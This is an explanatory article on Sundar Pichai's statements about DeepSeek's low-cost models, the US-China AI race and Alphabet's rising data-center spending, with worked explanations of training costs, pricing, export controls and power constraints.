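# Sundar Pichai on DeepSeek, China and the US-China AI race

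## DeepSeek's low-cost models and Pichai's earlier views on China

Sundar Pichai is the chief executive of Google and its parent company, Alphabet. In early 2025 he praised DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou whose low-cost models had just caused American technology shares to fall. He has since cited competition with China as a reason to build data centers faster and adopt national AI rules.

Pichai has a large stake in the subject. Google develops the Gemini AI models, rents computing power to other companies through Google Cloud, and designs its own AI chip, the TPU (tensor processing unit). According to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), Alphabet took in $127.58 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Google Cloud brought in $30.71 billion of that, about a quarter, and its revenue had more than doubled in a year. Pichai said the Gemini app had reached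 1 billion users. In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) attributed second-quarter cloud growth to demand for AI infrastructure and solutions.

Computing power is scarce enough that Google's businesses compete with one another for it. National Business Daily's *Google Is Sacrificing Short-Term Cloud Revenue for Frontier AI Research* (2026) reports that Pichai said in October 2026 that Google was moving some computing power from cloud customers to work on the most capable AI models. Developers who might have paid for Gemini can use a free rival model instead, though some of them will rent Google's machines to run it.

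Google offers few consumer services in mainland China. It left the consumer market in 2010, when it stopped censoring search results and sent visitors to its Hong Kong site amid hacking incidents and disputes with the authorities, according to Caixin's *Google Denies Rumors It Is Resuming Full Services on Chinese Mainland* (2025). GigaLaw's *Google Stops Offering Its Translation Services in Mainland China* (2022) reported the end of Google Translate, one of the few remaining consumer services, in 2022. Google still sells advertising and cloud services to Chinese businesses and tries to attract Chinese developers, and Chinese phone makers such as Xiaomi use its Android system, mostly without Google's apps. But it does not list mainland China or Hong Kong among the places where developers can use the Gemini API, the interface through which other software calls the model. Hong Kong did get the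 consumer version of Gemini, which Google announced in March 2026, according to Caixin's *Google to Open Gemini to All Users in Hong Kong* (2026). Google and DeepSeek therefore compete mainly outside China, for developers who can use either company's models.

### What Pichai said in 2023

Pichai thought highly of Chinese AI well before most Americans had heard of DeepSeek. On November 16, 2023, Emily Chang of Bloomberg interviewed him in San Francisco at the business summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). The Star's *China will be at forefront of AI, Alphabet’s Sundar Pichai says* (2023) reports that he called the scale of AI work in China "just astounding to see" and said it was "a given" that China would be at the forefront "in some ways".

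Pichai concluded that the US and China had to cooperate. He said lasting progress on AI would be impossible unless they were "deeply talking to each other", and he compared AI safety with climate change because if the technology goes wrong in one country, it goes wrong for everyone on the internet. He sounded hopeful about the technology itself. "I think we have to work hard to harness it," he said, adding that the same had been true of the industrial revolution (Newsday, 2023).

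Pichai made these remarks in 2023, when Joe Biden was president and Google had not yet released the first Gemini model. Xi Jinping was in San Francisco that same week. Pichai already thought China was strong in AI before DeepSeek's low-cost models, and he treated that strength as a reason for talks. The argument that it was a reason for America to build faster came later.

### How V3 and R1 work

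DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 the following month. V3 is a general-purpose language model. R1 is a version of it that DeepSeek trained further to reason through problems in writing before it answers. Both are open-weight models: anyone can download the trained parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, and run them. (Pichai and his interviewers usually say "open source".)

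This section discusses the costs of training and inference. Training is the computation that produces a model. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests, and its cost grows with use.

V3 keeps both costs down with a design called a mixture of experts. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion, about one eighteenth, for any one token (a word or piece of a word). *Assembly of Experts* (2025), a paper on recombining DeepSeek's models, describes the mechanism. Much of the network consists of separate blocks called experts. For each token, a small component called the router picks 8 of 256 experts, while shared experts process every token. Computation depends mostly on the active parameters, so V3 has the storage capacity of a very large model but a running cost closer to that of a small one. The chips must still hold all 671 billion parameters in memory.

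DeepSeek saved more by using lower-precision arithmetic. It did most of the heaviest multiplications in training with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. Shorter numbers take less memory, and chips multiply them faster. Rounding errors can build up over a long training run and spoil the result, so DeepSeek kept the more sensitive operations at higher precision.

R1's contribution was a training method, which Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues describe in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). They begin with an experimental model, R1-Zero, which they trained by applying reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) to the base version of V3, without worked examples of human reasoning. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and a simple program scored each answer on whether it was in the required format and whether it matched the known answer or, for code, passed the tests.

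Each answer's score, called its advantage, is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose 4 of 16 answers are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer gets roughly +1.7 and each wrong one roughly −0.6. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are right, or all wrong, the model learns nothing from the question. The older standard method estimates the expected reward with a second model, usually of similar size. Using the group's average instead saves memory and computation.

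On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high school students, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its answers grew longer, and it began to check and revise its own work. Its answers also mixed English with Chinese and were hard to read, so for R1 Guo and colleagues added rounds of training on example answers and on human preferences. R1 scored 79.8% on the same test, against 79.2% for o1, OpenAI's reasoning model at the time. The o1 score is OpenAI's own figure, because the DeepSeek researchers had trouble getting access to the model from mainland China. o1 scored higher than R1 on some other tests, including factual questions, where it scored 47.0% to R1's 30.1%.

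On January 24, 2025, R1 tied for first place with o1 and an experimental Google Gemini model in the style-adjusted rankings of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous answers. By that measure at least, Pichai's 2023 forecast had come true within 14 months.

### Export controls and the choice of chips

DeepSeek trained both models on Nvidia's H800 chip. In October 2022 the US government barred Nvidia from selling its A100 and H100 chips to China under export controls, which limit the advanced chips and related technology that companies may sell there. Nvidia then designed the H800 for the Chinese market, according to InnovationAus' *China’s DeepSeek says its AI model cost just US $294,000 to train*. To comply with the controls, Nvidia slowed the links between chips. This is a problem for a mixture of experts, where data must travel constantly between experts on different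 machines. DeepSeek's engineers wrote software to send the data while the chips were calculating. In 2023 the US government barred the H800 too. Nvidia has confirmed that DeepSeek's H800s arrived before that restriction took effect, as The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reported.

It is hard to say how much of DeepSeek's savings came from the export controls. The controls gave the company a strong reason to economize, and some of its engineering works around a specific limitation of the H800. But the largest saving came from the mixture-of-experts design, which was not a response to scarcity alone. The French company Mistral, which faced no such controls, released a model of this type in late 2023. There is also some doubt about whether DeepSeek used only the chips it has described. American officials suspected it of having H100s, and the US government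 opened an inquiry into purchases through Singapore. DeepSeek has acknowledged using A100s for early experiments on a smaller model.

### What the $5.6 million covers

DeepSeek arrived at its well-known $5.576 million cost figure for V3 by multiplying about 2.788 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour) by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Its cluster had 2,048 H800 chips, so the run amounts to just under two months. DeepSeek added the corresponding figures for R1 in September 2025, when the journal *Nature* published the R1 paper.

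| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3, full training | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating example answers for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

The figure of 2.788 million GPU-hours for training V3 is believable. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which makes about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. To finish in that many GPU-hours, each chip would have to sustain around 330 trillion operations a second, roughly a sixth of the H800's rated 8-bit speed.

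The figure excludes the cost of "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data", according to DeepSeek's own report on V3. (An ablation experiment removes or changes one part of a model to find out what that part contributes.) This exclusion also covers failed or abandoned runs before the final one. The figure omits salaries and the purchase price of the chips because it counts only chip hours at an assumed rent. heise online's *DeepSeek* describes the rent as hypothetical and the total as probably a small part of the real cost. Outside estimates for V3 as a whole range from tens of millions of dollars to several hundred million, according to The Decoder, which suggests that little is known about the cost outside the company.

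In Paris on February 10, 2025, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory, called the idea that DeepSeek had developed its system for under $6 million "exaggerated and a little bit misleading" (Sun and Mackenzie, 2025, *Google AI chief says DeepSeek’s cost claims are ‘exaggerated’*). He said DeepSeek "seems to have only reported the cost of the final training round".

He was right about the figure's scope, which DeepSeek had already stated in print. The exaggeration came mostly from other people's interpretations of the number. In Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, the researcher Nathan Lambert began by warning that "the cited numbers are not yet true". After a reader pointed to DeepSeek's caveat, he added a correction saying that his complaint was about the public reaction. Even so, $5.6 million for a final run was cheap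 by the standards of the time. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in 2023 that what he called foundational model training cost "much more" than $100 million. He gave no breakdown, so nobody can tell how much of the gap reflects efficiency and how much reflects differences in which costs were counted.

Hassabis made two further claims with less evidence. He said that Gemini was more cost-efficient than DeepSeek for a given performance, but gave no figures: "We just don't talk about it very much." He also said, without giving specifics, that DeepSeek seemed to have relied on Western models "to distill from", meaning that it had trained on their outputs. If true, this would be a hidden subsidy, since someone else had paid to produce the knowledge. DeepSeek's researchers denied that R1 learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, though they accepted that V3's training data, gathered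 from the web, contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, could not rule out copying. But he said in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* that other laboratories' attempts to replicate the method suggest it works well enough without copying.

### The market fall and the question for Alphabet

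On Monday, January 27, 2025, Nvidia's shares fell 17% and the company lost $589 billion in market value, which *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025) records as the largest one-day loss of any company in history. Fortune (2025) reported that shares in other AI hardware companies also fell steeply, including Broadcom and the chip manufacturer TSMC. When investors sold, the only cost figure available was for V3, and DeepSeek did not publish R1's until eight months later.

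The fear was about capital expenditure (capex), which is a company's spending on long-lived assets, here mainly servers and data centers. Nvidia's sales are its customers' capex, and Alphabet is among the biggest spenders. If a Chinese company with second-best chips could train a model near the frontier for a few million dollars, the tens of billions Alphabet spends on data centers might be hard to justify.

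Part of the answer is that the two figures aren't comparable, because the $5.6 million was the cost of one training run and the billions are the cost of a whole infrastructure. Alphabet's data centers also run inference for Google's own products and serve its cloud customers, and a cheaper training run reduces neither load.

V3's design also lowers the cost of inference, since only one eighteenth of the model works on each token, as in training. R1 pushes that cost back up because it may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers. Nvidia made the same point on the day of the crash, when it praised DeepSeek's model as "a perfect example of Test Time Scaling", the practice of getting better answers by using more computation when the model runs. Whether cheaper models would reduce or increase the need for data centers therefore depended on how much more people would use AI once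 it cost less, which DeepSeek's papers could not settle. Alphabet was due to report its results the following week, and Pichai would have to tell investors which outcome he was planning for.

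## February 2025: Pichai praises DeepSeek and defends $75 billion of spending

On February 4, 2025, eight days after the market fall, Alphabet's chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, told analysts that the company expected to spend about $75 billion on capital projects that year. It had spent $52.5 billion in 2024, and Wall Street had expected about $58 billion for 2025, according to Cyprus Mail (2025).

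### Pichai's answer to Goldman Sachs

Alphabet's transcript, *2024 Q4 Earnings Call* (2025), has the full exchange on DeepSeek. Eric Sheridan of Goldman Sachs asked Pichai for his view of "the news that came out of China" and what it might mean for Alphabet. Sheridan said investors had been asking a lot about the long-term cost of AI as the work moved from training to inference.

Pichai began by calling DeepSeek a "tremendous team" that had done "very, very good work". He then said that companies can do a great deal to serve models efficiently, and that Gemini led "the Pareto frontier of cost performance and latency" (latency is how long a user waits for a response). He called 2.0 Flash, from Google's line of faster, cheaper models, and 2.0 Flash Thinking, which reasons before it answers, as R1 does, "some of the most efficient models out there", including in comparison with V3 and R1. He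 credited Google's "full-stack" approach, in which it develops the chips, software, models and products itself and can fit each to the others.

In the rest of his answer, Pichai said inference had taken a growing share of spending relative to training over the previous three years. He welcomed this because inference supports businesses that earn a good return on capital. He said reasoning models such as R1 would speed up the shift. He also expected the cost of using AI to keep falling, "which will make more use cases feasible", and said Alphabet was investing because of that opportunity.

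The efficiency claim is largely independent of the case for spending. Google could need more data centers, or build too many, whether or not it is more efficient than DeepSeek.

### What it means to lead a Pareto frontier

A model is on the Pareto frontier if no other model is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Take four imaginary models:

| Model | Test score | Price per million tokens | Seconds to answer |
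|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | $1 | 9 |
| B | 80 | $2 | 3 |
| C | 90 | $5 | 9 |
| D | 75 | $3 | 12 |

On score and price alone, A beats B because it scores the same and costs less. A also beats D, which is worse in every column. No model beats A or C, so those two make up the frontier. If waiting time also counts, B joins them because it answers three times as fast as A.

Each added measure makes it easier for a model to be on the frontier, and one of Pichai's three was speed, where Flash was especially strong. A frontier usually includes models from several companies, so "leading" it has no exact meaning. Pichai was claiming at least that Gemini models were on it, and he could also have meant that they had displaced DeepSeek's.

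### Gemini 2.0 Flash against V3 and R1

DeepSeek's prices changed that same week. DeepSeek (2024) had launched V3 with a discount that kept its price at that of its predecessor, V2, until February 8. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* lists that rate as $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.28 per million output tokens. The discount ended at 16:00 UTC, according to Apidog's *DeepSeek API*, a copy of the company's price page. That was midnight in China, so TechNode (2025) dates the new price to February 9. Google released 2.0 Flash for general use on February 5, the day after the call, at $0.10 for input and $0.40 for output, according to Neowin's *Google announces Gemini 2.0 Flash GA and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite public preview*. R1's price comes from DeepSeek's (2025) launch announcement.

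| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Average at 3 input tokens to 1 output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $0.10 | $0.40 | $0.175 |
| V3, until February 8 | $0.14 | $0.28 | $0.175 |
| V3, from February 9 | $0.27 | $1.10 | $0.478 |
| R1 | $0.55 | $2.19 | $0.960 |

The last column uses the three-to-one mix from the *State of AI Q1 2025 Highlights Report* (2025) by Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. At that mix, Flash and V3 cost exactly the same through February 8. V3 was cheaper for short questions with long answers, and Flash for long documents with short answers. (DeepSeek also charged much less for repeated input that it still had in a cache.) From February 9, V3 cost 2.7 times as much as Flash. R1 cost 5.5 times as much as Flash per token, and even more per answer, because DeepSeek bills R1's written reasoning as output. Artificial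 Analysis found that the median reasoning model used up to ten times as many tokens as the median ordinary one on the same tests.

Flash was also faster. Artificial Analysis measured it at 168.8 tokens a second, after a 0.46-second wait for the first token, according to *Gemini Thinks Faster*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. DeepSeek advertised 60 tokens a second for V3, and the research group Epoch AI put R1 at around 50.

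Flash and V3 were about equal in quality. A later copy of the Chatbot Arena scores, in Cherry Studio's *Model Rankings*, has Flash at 1361 and V3 at 1358, a gap smaller than the margin of error. The results for Flash Thinking and R1 were mixed. The Decoder's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking* reported that Flash Thinking took first place in the Arena in January. In the companies' own tests, it beat R1 on graduate-level science questions, 74.2% to 71.5%, but lost on AIME 2024, 73.3% to 79.8%. Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (Jan 2025)* gives R1 139 and Flash Thinking 134 on an index of overall capability that combines many benchmarks.

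Pichai's claim about 2.0 Flash is right if efficiency means quality and speed for the price. Voters rated Flash as highly as V3, it ran almost three times as fast, and it cost less once DeepSeek's discount ended. V3, as DeepSeek sold it, was therefore behind the frontier on those measures. R1 remained on the frontier because it was better at hard mathematics than either Flash model. Flash Thinking had no price to compare, since Google was giving it away as an experimental model.

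Some of the coverage overstated his claim. The headline of CRN's *Google Q4 2024 Earnings* had Pichai calling DeepSeek's models "less 'efficient'" than Gemini's, and the first sentence described him as taking "shots" at them. Pichai had called Gemini's models "some of the most efficient", which leaves open that DeepSeek's are equally efficient. RTÉ's *Alphabet plans massive capex hike, reports cloud revenue growth slowed* came closer to his meaning with "comparable in efficiency". Hassabis said outright that Gemini was more efficient six days later in Paris.

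### Why a price list does not show the cost

Later in the call, Ross Sandler of Barclays asked about the "raw cost of generating inference tokens" on Google's TPUs, as distinct from the prices Google charged, and how much more efficient Google was than other cloud companies. Pichai gave no figure but said that the prices already reflected the cost advantage: "When we price outside, we pass on the differentiation."

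Companies add different margins to their costs, so prices alone don't settle the matter. DeepSeek nearly quadrupled V3's output price on February 9 without changing the model. Later that month it cut off-peak prices by up to 75%, according to The News International's *Chinese AI DeepSeek cuts off-peak pricing for developers by up to 75%*. In August 2026 it raised the peak output price of a newer model, V4-Flash, from $0.28 to $1.32, Fortune (2026) reported. R1 has the same architecture as V3, so its tokens cost about as much to produce, but DeepSeek charged twice V3's full price for them. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for o1, compared with $2.19 for R1, and Epoch AI attributed most of the difference to OpenAI's margins.

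DeepSeek published some of its own costs a few weeks after the call. Over 24 hours, V3 and R1 together processed 608 billion input tokens, 56.3% of them from the cache, and produced 168 billion output tokens, according to The Decoder. Capital Brief's *China's DeepSeek reveals massive 'theoretical' margins* gives the cost as $87,072, again at an assumed rent of $2 an hour per chip. The same day's tokens would have brought in very different sums under different price lists:

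| Price list | Revenue from the day's tokens |
|---|---|
| V3, introductory | $89,000 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, with no cache discount | $128,000 |
| V3, full price | $280,000 |
| R1 | $562,000 |

The last row matches DeepSeek's own "theoretical" revenue of $562,027. Its real revenue was "substantially lower", partly because much of the service was free. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) had raised the issue of "subsidized inference pricing" in late January. By these figures, V3's introductory price just about covered chip rental, but not salaries or research.

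The second row matters most for Pichai's claim because it shows that DeepSeek could have charged Google's prices for all this traffic and still paid for its chips. Google's lower price is therefore weak evidence that its costs were lower. Google's costs may have been lower, since it designs its own chips, but it published no comparable figures.

### When cheaper AI means more spending

Spending is price multiplied by quantity, so a price cut raises total spending only if use grows by a larger factor than the price falls. After a 90% price cut, for example, use has to grow tenfold to keep spending level.

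Pichai gave a real example the following week in his Paris speech, *The AI Action Summit* (2025). He said that the price developers paid per million tokens had fallen 97% in 18 months, from $4 to 13 cents. A developer using a billion tokens a month would have paid $4,000 at the old price and would pay $130 at the new one. If that use grew tenfold, the bill would be $1,300. It would reach $4,000 again only at about 31 billion tokens a month.

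Google's figures suggest that demand grew faster than prices fell, but they don't prove it. Pichai said on the call that usage of Vertex AI, Google's platform for AI developers, had increased 20-fold during 2024. The price drop he described in Paris comes to about tenfold over 12 months if the pace was steady, so spending would have roughly doubled. But he did not define "usage", and the number of Vertex customers had grown fivefold, so the average customer's use rose only about fourfold. His better evidence was that cloud customers were using more than eight times as much computing capacity as 18 months earlier. Data centers supply that capacity, and demand for it rose while tokens got cheaper. However, the figure covers training as well as inference, and newer chips do more work for the money, so spending may have risen less than eightfold.

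Rough estimates from Artificial Analysis illustrate how this could continue. It estimates that smaller models cut the computation for a given task to a tenth, and that better software and better chips each cut costs to a third, for a combined 90-fold saving. But larger models need about 5 times the computation per query, reasoning models write 10 times the tokens, and agents (systems that chain many model calls to finish a task) make 20 times the requests, for a combined 1,000-fold increase. A task that uses all three would therefore cost about 11 times as much as before, even after the savings. Most everyday questions need none of the three, so the total cost depends on how many people come to want tasks that do.

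Ashkenazi had more immediate evidence of demand. "We exited the year with more demand than we had available capacity," she said, and this had held back cloud revenue. The shortage was a good reason to build in the short run, but it could not show how customers would respond to DeepSeek. It occurred in the last quarter of 2024, before R1 existed, and V3 was only a few days old when the quarter ended.

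More use doesn't guarantee a profit for Alphabet either. If rivals offer similar models for less, most of the gain goes to customers. Axios' *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero* (2026) made this point again 18 months later, arguing that tens of billions of dollars may buy a slightly better model and only a temporary lead. It also gave the same counterargument as Pichai, that cheaper AI could create enough new demand to make up for thin margins. Demand did grow, and Google Cloud's quarterly revenue rose from $12 billion when Pichai made his argument to $30.71 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua.

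### Investors' doubts

Investors did not have those later figures. Alphabet's shares were down 7.9% on the afternoon after the call, according to *Google-owner stock sinks after unveiling spending hike, posts cloud revenue miss* (2025). DeepSeek was only part of the reason, as cloud revenue had also missed forecasts and its growth had slowed from 35% to 30%.

Dave Wagner of Aptus Capital Advisors, which held Alphabet stock, said in DealStreetAsia's *Alphabet lines up $75b spend on AI this year* that DeepSeek had started to show the market that "some things can be done a little bit more efficiently", and that investors might be starting to dislike ever-rising capital spending. Gil Luria of D.A. Davidson told reporters that Google seemed to be "falling into the same trap Microsoft has fallen into". ThePrint reported that analysts saw Alphabet, whose high-margin search business had needed little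 capital, turning into a company that needed a lot of it.

Alphabet could afford the plan. Its free cash flow in 2024, the cash left over after capex, was $72.8 billion, more than three times the planned increase. The return was less clear. Michael Nathanson of MoffettNathanson asked Ashkenazi how she would judge whether this was "the right level of spend". She described a strict internal process for allocating capacity, and said that Google could move machines between Search, Google DeepMind and cloud customers if demand shifted. That flexibility lowers the risk of idle data centers, but she gave no target for the return. She also warned that depreciation, which spreads the cost of equipment over the years it is in use, would grow faster in 2025 than the 28% it grew in 2024.

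Pichai defended the spending on purely commercial grounds, talking about customers, costs and returns. He never mentioned China, national security or an American lead, even though Sheridan's question had brought up China. When another analyst asked about AI agents, he said the market was "very far from a zero-sum game".

### The Dubai remarks

Pichai discussed DeepSeek again the following week, speaking by video to the World Governments Summit in Dubai. His host was Omar Al Olama, the United Arab Emirates' minister for AI. Inc. Arabia's *Sundar Pichai And HE Omar AlOlama Discuss The Future Of AI* has the fullest text of his remarks. He repeated that DeepSeek had done "very, very good work" and said "it shows how global this AI development is." He expected Alphabet to be "a leading player" and thought it natural that others would do well too, as several companies had on the internet.

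He also said DeepSeek had attracted so much attention because people had seen that they could have "an efficient model, open source, and something everyone can immediately access". MarketBeat and others repeated this remark without the surrounding conversation. It comes from the Dubai session, although Google's own selection of quotations, *World Governments Summit in Dubai*, leaves out DeepSeek.

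On the earnings call, Pichai had compared the companies' models on efficiency, where Google did well. In Dubai he also brought up openness, which Gemini Flash lacked. Developers could use Flash at a low price, but they could not download it, modify it or run it on their own machines.

He advised governments to invest in infrastructure and skills, open up public data and regulate in a balanced way. He said most people were "underestimating the infrastructure transition". He also called for global standards on AI risk, much as he had called for cooperation with China in 2023.

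## May 2025 to 2026: how close China is and how fast America can build

On May 16, 2025, three months after his Dubai appearance, Pichai gave a fuller account of how DeepSeek had changed his view of China. He was speaking to David Friedberg, a host of the All-In podcast who had started at Google on the same day as him in 2004. Friedberg asked what he had learned from DeepSeek's model about work in China "that we're not seeing", according to the transcript from The Singju Post (2025).

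Pichai said that nobody who reads AI research papers would underestimate China, which had "extraordinary talent". Still, he said, "all of us had to adjust our priors [prior beliefs] a little bit", because DeepSeek had shown that Chinese developers were "even closer to the frontier than most people maybe assume". He expected China to be "very, very competitive" at this frontier of the most capable AI models.

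He also said his February claim about efficiency came from Google's benchmarking of DeepSeek's work against Flash. He gave no figures but said Google had found that Flash "was as efficient, or you could argue, in some ways better".

### Did export controls make DeepSeek efficient?

Pichai said DeepSeek's engineers "had to work in a hardware constrained way", and he thought this had driven many of their innovations and much of DeepSeek's efficiency. He didn't mention export controls, but they were the main reason DeepSeek had weaker chips than its American rivals.

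If he is right, the controls had a side effect their designers did not want, and because DeepSeek published its methods, other companies in both China and the US could economize in the same way.

It doesn't follow that the controls backfired. A laboratory's capability depends roughly on the number of chips it has multiplied by how much it gets out of each. Suppose the controls cut a laboratory's computing power to a quarter of what it would have bought, and the pressure doubles its efficiency. It would still have only half the effective computing power it would have had without the controls. The controls backfire only if the efficiency gain they cause more than makes up for the lost chips. Pichai did not estimate either in his remark.

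Google's own record suggests that much of the gain would have happened anyway. Pichai said in Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026) that Google had cut the unit cost of serving Gemini by 78% during 2025, which is more than a fourfold improvement, and no government was limiting its chip purchases. (Google was short of computing power too, but because of customer demand.)

### How far behind Chinese models are

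"Closer than most people assume" is hard to test because it is partly a claim about what people assume, but the gap itself is easier to measure. Epoch AI takes a Chinese model's score on its capability index and checks how much earlier an American model reached it. In January 2026, it estimated that the lag had averaged seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. Every model that led the index over that period was American.

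In September 2025 the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat DeepSeek's best, V3.1, on almost all of them, and the gap was largest in software engineering and cybersecurity. CAISI also found that one of the American models cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance, which fits Pichai's view that DeepSeek had no special advantage in efficiency. CAISI is part of a government that wants American AI to win, but Epoch AI, which is not, also found the American models ahead.

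So Pichai was right if "close" means months rather than years. He was speaking soon after an unusually good moment for China, since R1 had arrived only about four months after OpenAI previewed o1. A lag of seven months can matter a lot when models improve this quickly. Pichai made a similar point in April 2026 about Gemma 4, Google's small open-weight model, when he called its distance from the frontier "both huge and not so huge in terms of time".

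By May 2026 Pichai was putting more emphasis on the gap between AI labs. "A few labs are really at the frontier and then there's a big gap," he told the interviewer Matthew Berman, according to Axios' *How Google plans to win the AI war* (2026). He did not say which labs he meant, or whether any were Chinese. Public tests may understate the American lead, because they cover only models that outsiders can use. Anthropic, for example, had by then given its Mythos model to only a handful of companies.

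### Power, permits and electricians

In the All-In interview, Friedberg turned the conversation from models to electricity. He said the US was going from 1 terawatt to 2 by 2040 while China was going from 3 to 8, and asked where that left the two countries. Pichai agreed that electricity was the most likely constraint on AI progress and said he worried about it "a lot".

Friedberg's starting figures are about right as measures of generating capacity, the most that all power plants could produce at once. The US Energy Information Administration put American capacity at about 1.2 terawatts at the end of 2024, and China's National Energy Administration reported 3.35 terawatts for China. But capacity overstates China's lead in electricity produced, because solar and wind plants, which run well below their maximum most of the time, make up a larger share of China's capacity. According to official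 figures, China generated about 10.1 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2024 and the US about 4.3 trillion, so China's output was about 2.3 times America's, while its capacity was about 2.8 times as large.

| | United States | China | China relative to US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity, end of 2024 | 1.2 terawatts | 3.35 terawatts | 2.8 times |
| Electricity generated, 2024 | 4.3 trillion kWh | 10.1 trillion kWh | 2.3 times |
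| Friedberg's capacity figures for 2040 | 2 terawatts | 8 terawatts | 4 times |

The last row is a forecast, and Friedberg gave no source for it. He also said that Elon Musk wanted a terawatt of computing power, which Friedberg compared with the entire capacity of the US. That comparison understates the amount, because American plants produce about half a terawatt on average. A terawatt of chips running day and night would use about twice the country's current output.

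Pichai called the shortage "an execution challenge" because the technologies needed already exist. He listed solar power with batteries, which he thought people would keep underestimating, along with nuclear and geothermal energy. He said the grid needed upgrading and permits for new transmission lines needed to come faster. After that, he said, the limit might be workers, since many electricians were leaving the workforce as demand for them surged.

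Google's cloud business was already short of supply that year, and Pichai said projects were running late because of permits or a lack of electricians. He brought up China himself and said the US had to solve these problems soon "to be competitive with China". He was optimistic that it would, saying there had never been a time when the US didn't "meet these moments".

National electricity totals are a poor measure of that kind of delay. A data center can wait years for a grid connection in a country with plenty of electricity, or get one quickly in a country with less. The delays Pichai described are better evidence for his argument than Friedberg's terawatt figures, although Pichai did not say how many projects were late or by how long.

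### Wafers, memory and building ten times faster

Pichai's list had changed by April 7, 2026, when he appeared on Cheeky Pint, a podcast hosted by Stripe co-founder John Collison. The investor Elad Gil joined them. Collison suggested that Google couldn't spend $400 billion in a year because not enough parts and power were available. "You can't find a number of electricians we would need," Pichai replied.

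He now put "wafer starts" first among the constraints, meaning the number of silicon discs that factories begin making into chips in a given period. Permits and the ability to build came next, followed by critical components, above all memory. He said there was "no way" that the leading memory companies would dramatically increase their capacity in the short term. He called power, which he had accepted as the most likely constraint a year earlier, "more solvable".

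The change of order matters for his comparison with China. A data center needs chips, memory, power and a building, so whichever is scarcest sets the limit. If a company has chips for ten sites, power for nine and permits for seven, it can run seven. Three more permits would raise the total only to nine, because power would then run short. Pichai made the same point to Berman a month later, saying that when you solve one bottleneck, "something else becomes a bottleneck".

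China builds power plants and data centers quickly, but export controls limit its access to the best chips. The US can buy those chips but builds slowly. Pichai said in April that wafers were the tightest limit. If so, faster permits in Texas or Nevada would add less computing power than his admiration for China's building speed suggests, because most advanced chips are made in Taiwan. Faster building would matter more as chip and memory supplies grew, and Pichai expected those shortages to ease over time.

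Pichai said of construction that "you're in awe of the pace in China". He said the US needed to learn to build much faster, and asked what it would take "to do things 10X faster in the physical world". At that speed, a data center that now takes three years would be finished in under four months, leaving little time for public hearings or environmental reviews.

### What local opponents say

Pichai anticipated that problem when he told Collison and Gil that there could be "growing resistance", so building quickly wasn't as simple as "a few people deciding we want to build fast". Collison mentioned that some places had already put moratoriums on data centers.

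On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states decided on 41 local ballot measures to restrict data center construction, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. Opponents of data centers won nearly all of them. Capital B reported that the industry's only victory was in Harwood, North Dakota, and that opponents elsewhere had objected to higher utility bills, water use and air pollution.

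These 41 places are not a fair sample of the country, since measures usually reach the ballot where opposition is already strong. Still, data centers lost in almost all of them, which suggests that the opposition is more than a few activists. Competition with China is also a weak answer to residents' complaints, because the whole country would share any advantage over China while one town bears the noise, the water use and the new power lines. A town that refuses a data center gives up very little of the national benefit, especially if the company then builds it elsewhere.

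Pichai's proposals in these interviews were mostly about removing delays and training workers. They would help a company build in a town that already wants the project. To win over a town that doesn't, the company would probably have to offer residents something, such as paying for its own grid upgrades or guaranteeing that household bills won't rise.

### From $75 billion to $200 billion

Alphabet's spending plans grew quickly despite these constraints. In October 2025 it raised its capex forecast for that year for the second time, to $91–93 billion, according to a summary by moomoo. It spent about $91.4 billion, based on subtracting free cash flow from operating cash flow in its results. Its first forecast for 2026 was about twice as high, and it has raised that forecast twice since.

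| When Alphabet gave the forecast | Year covered | Planned capex |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 2025 | $75 billion |
| July 2025 | 2025 | $85 billion |
| October 2025 | 2025 | $91–93 billion |
| February 2026 | 2026 | $175–185 billion |
| By May 2026 | 2026 | $180–190 billion |
| July 2026 | 2026 | $195–205 billion |

S&P Global (2026) reported the July figure and said about 60% of the money would go to servers and the rest to data centers and networking equipment. For comparison, Alphabet spent $31 billion in 2022, according to Pichai's May keynote at Google's developer conference (*Sundar Pichai Opening Remarks*, 2026).

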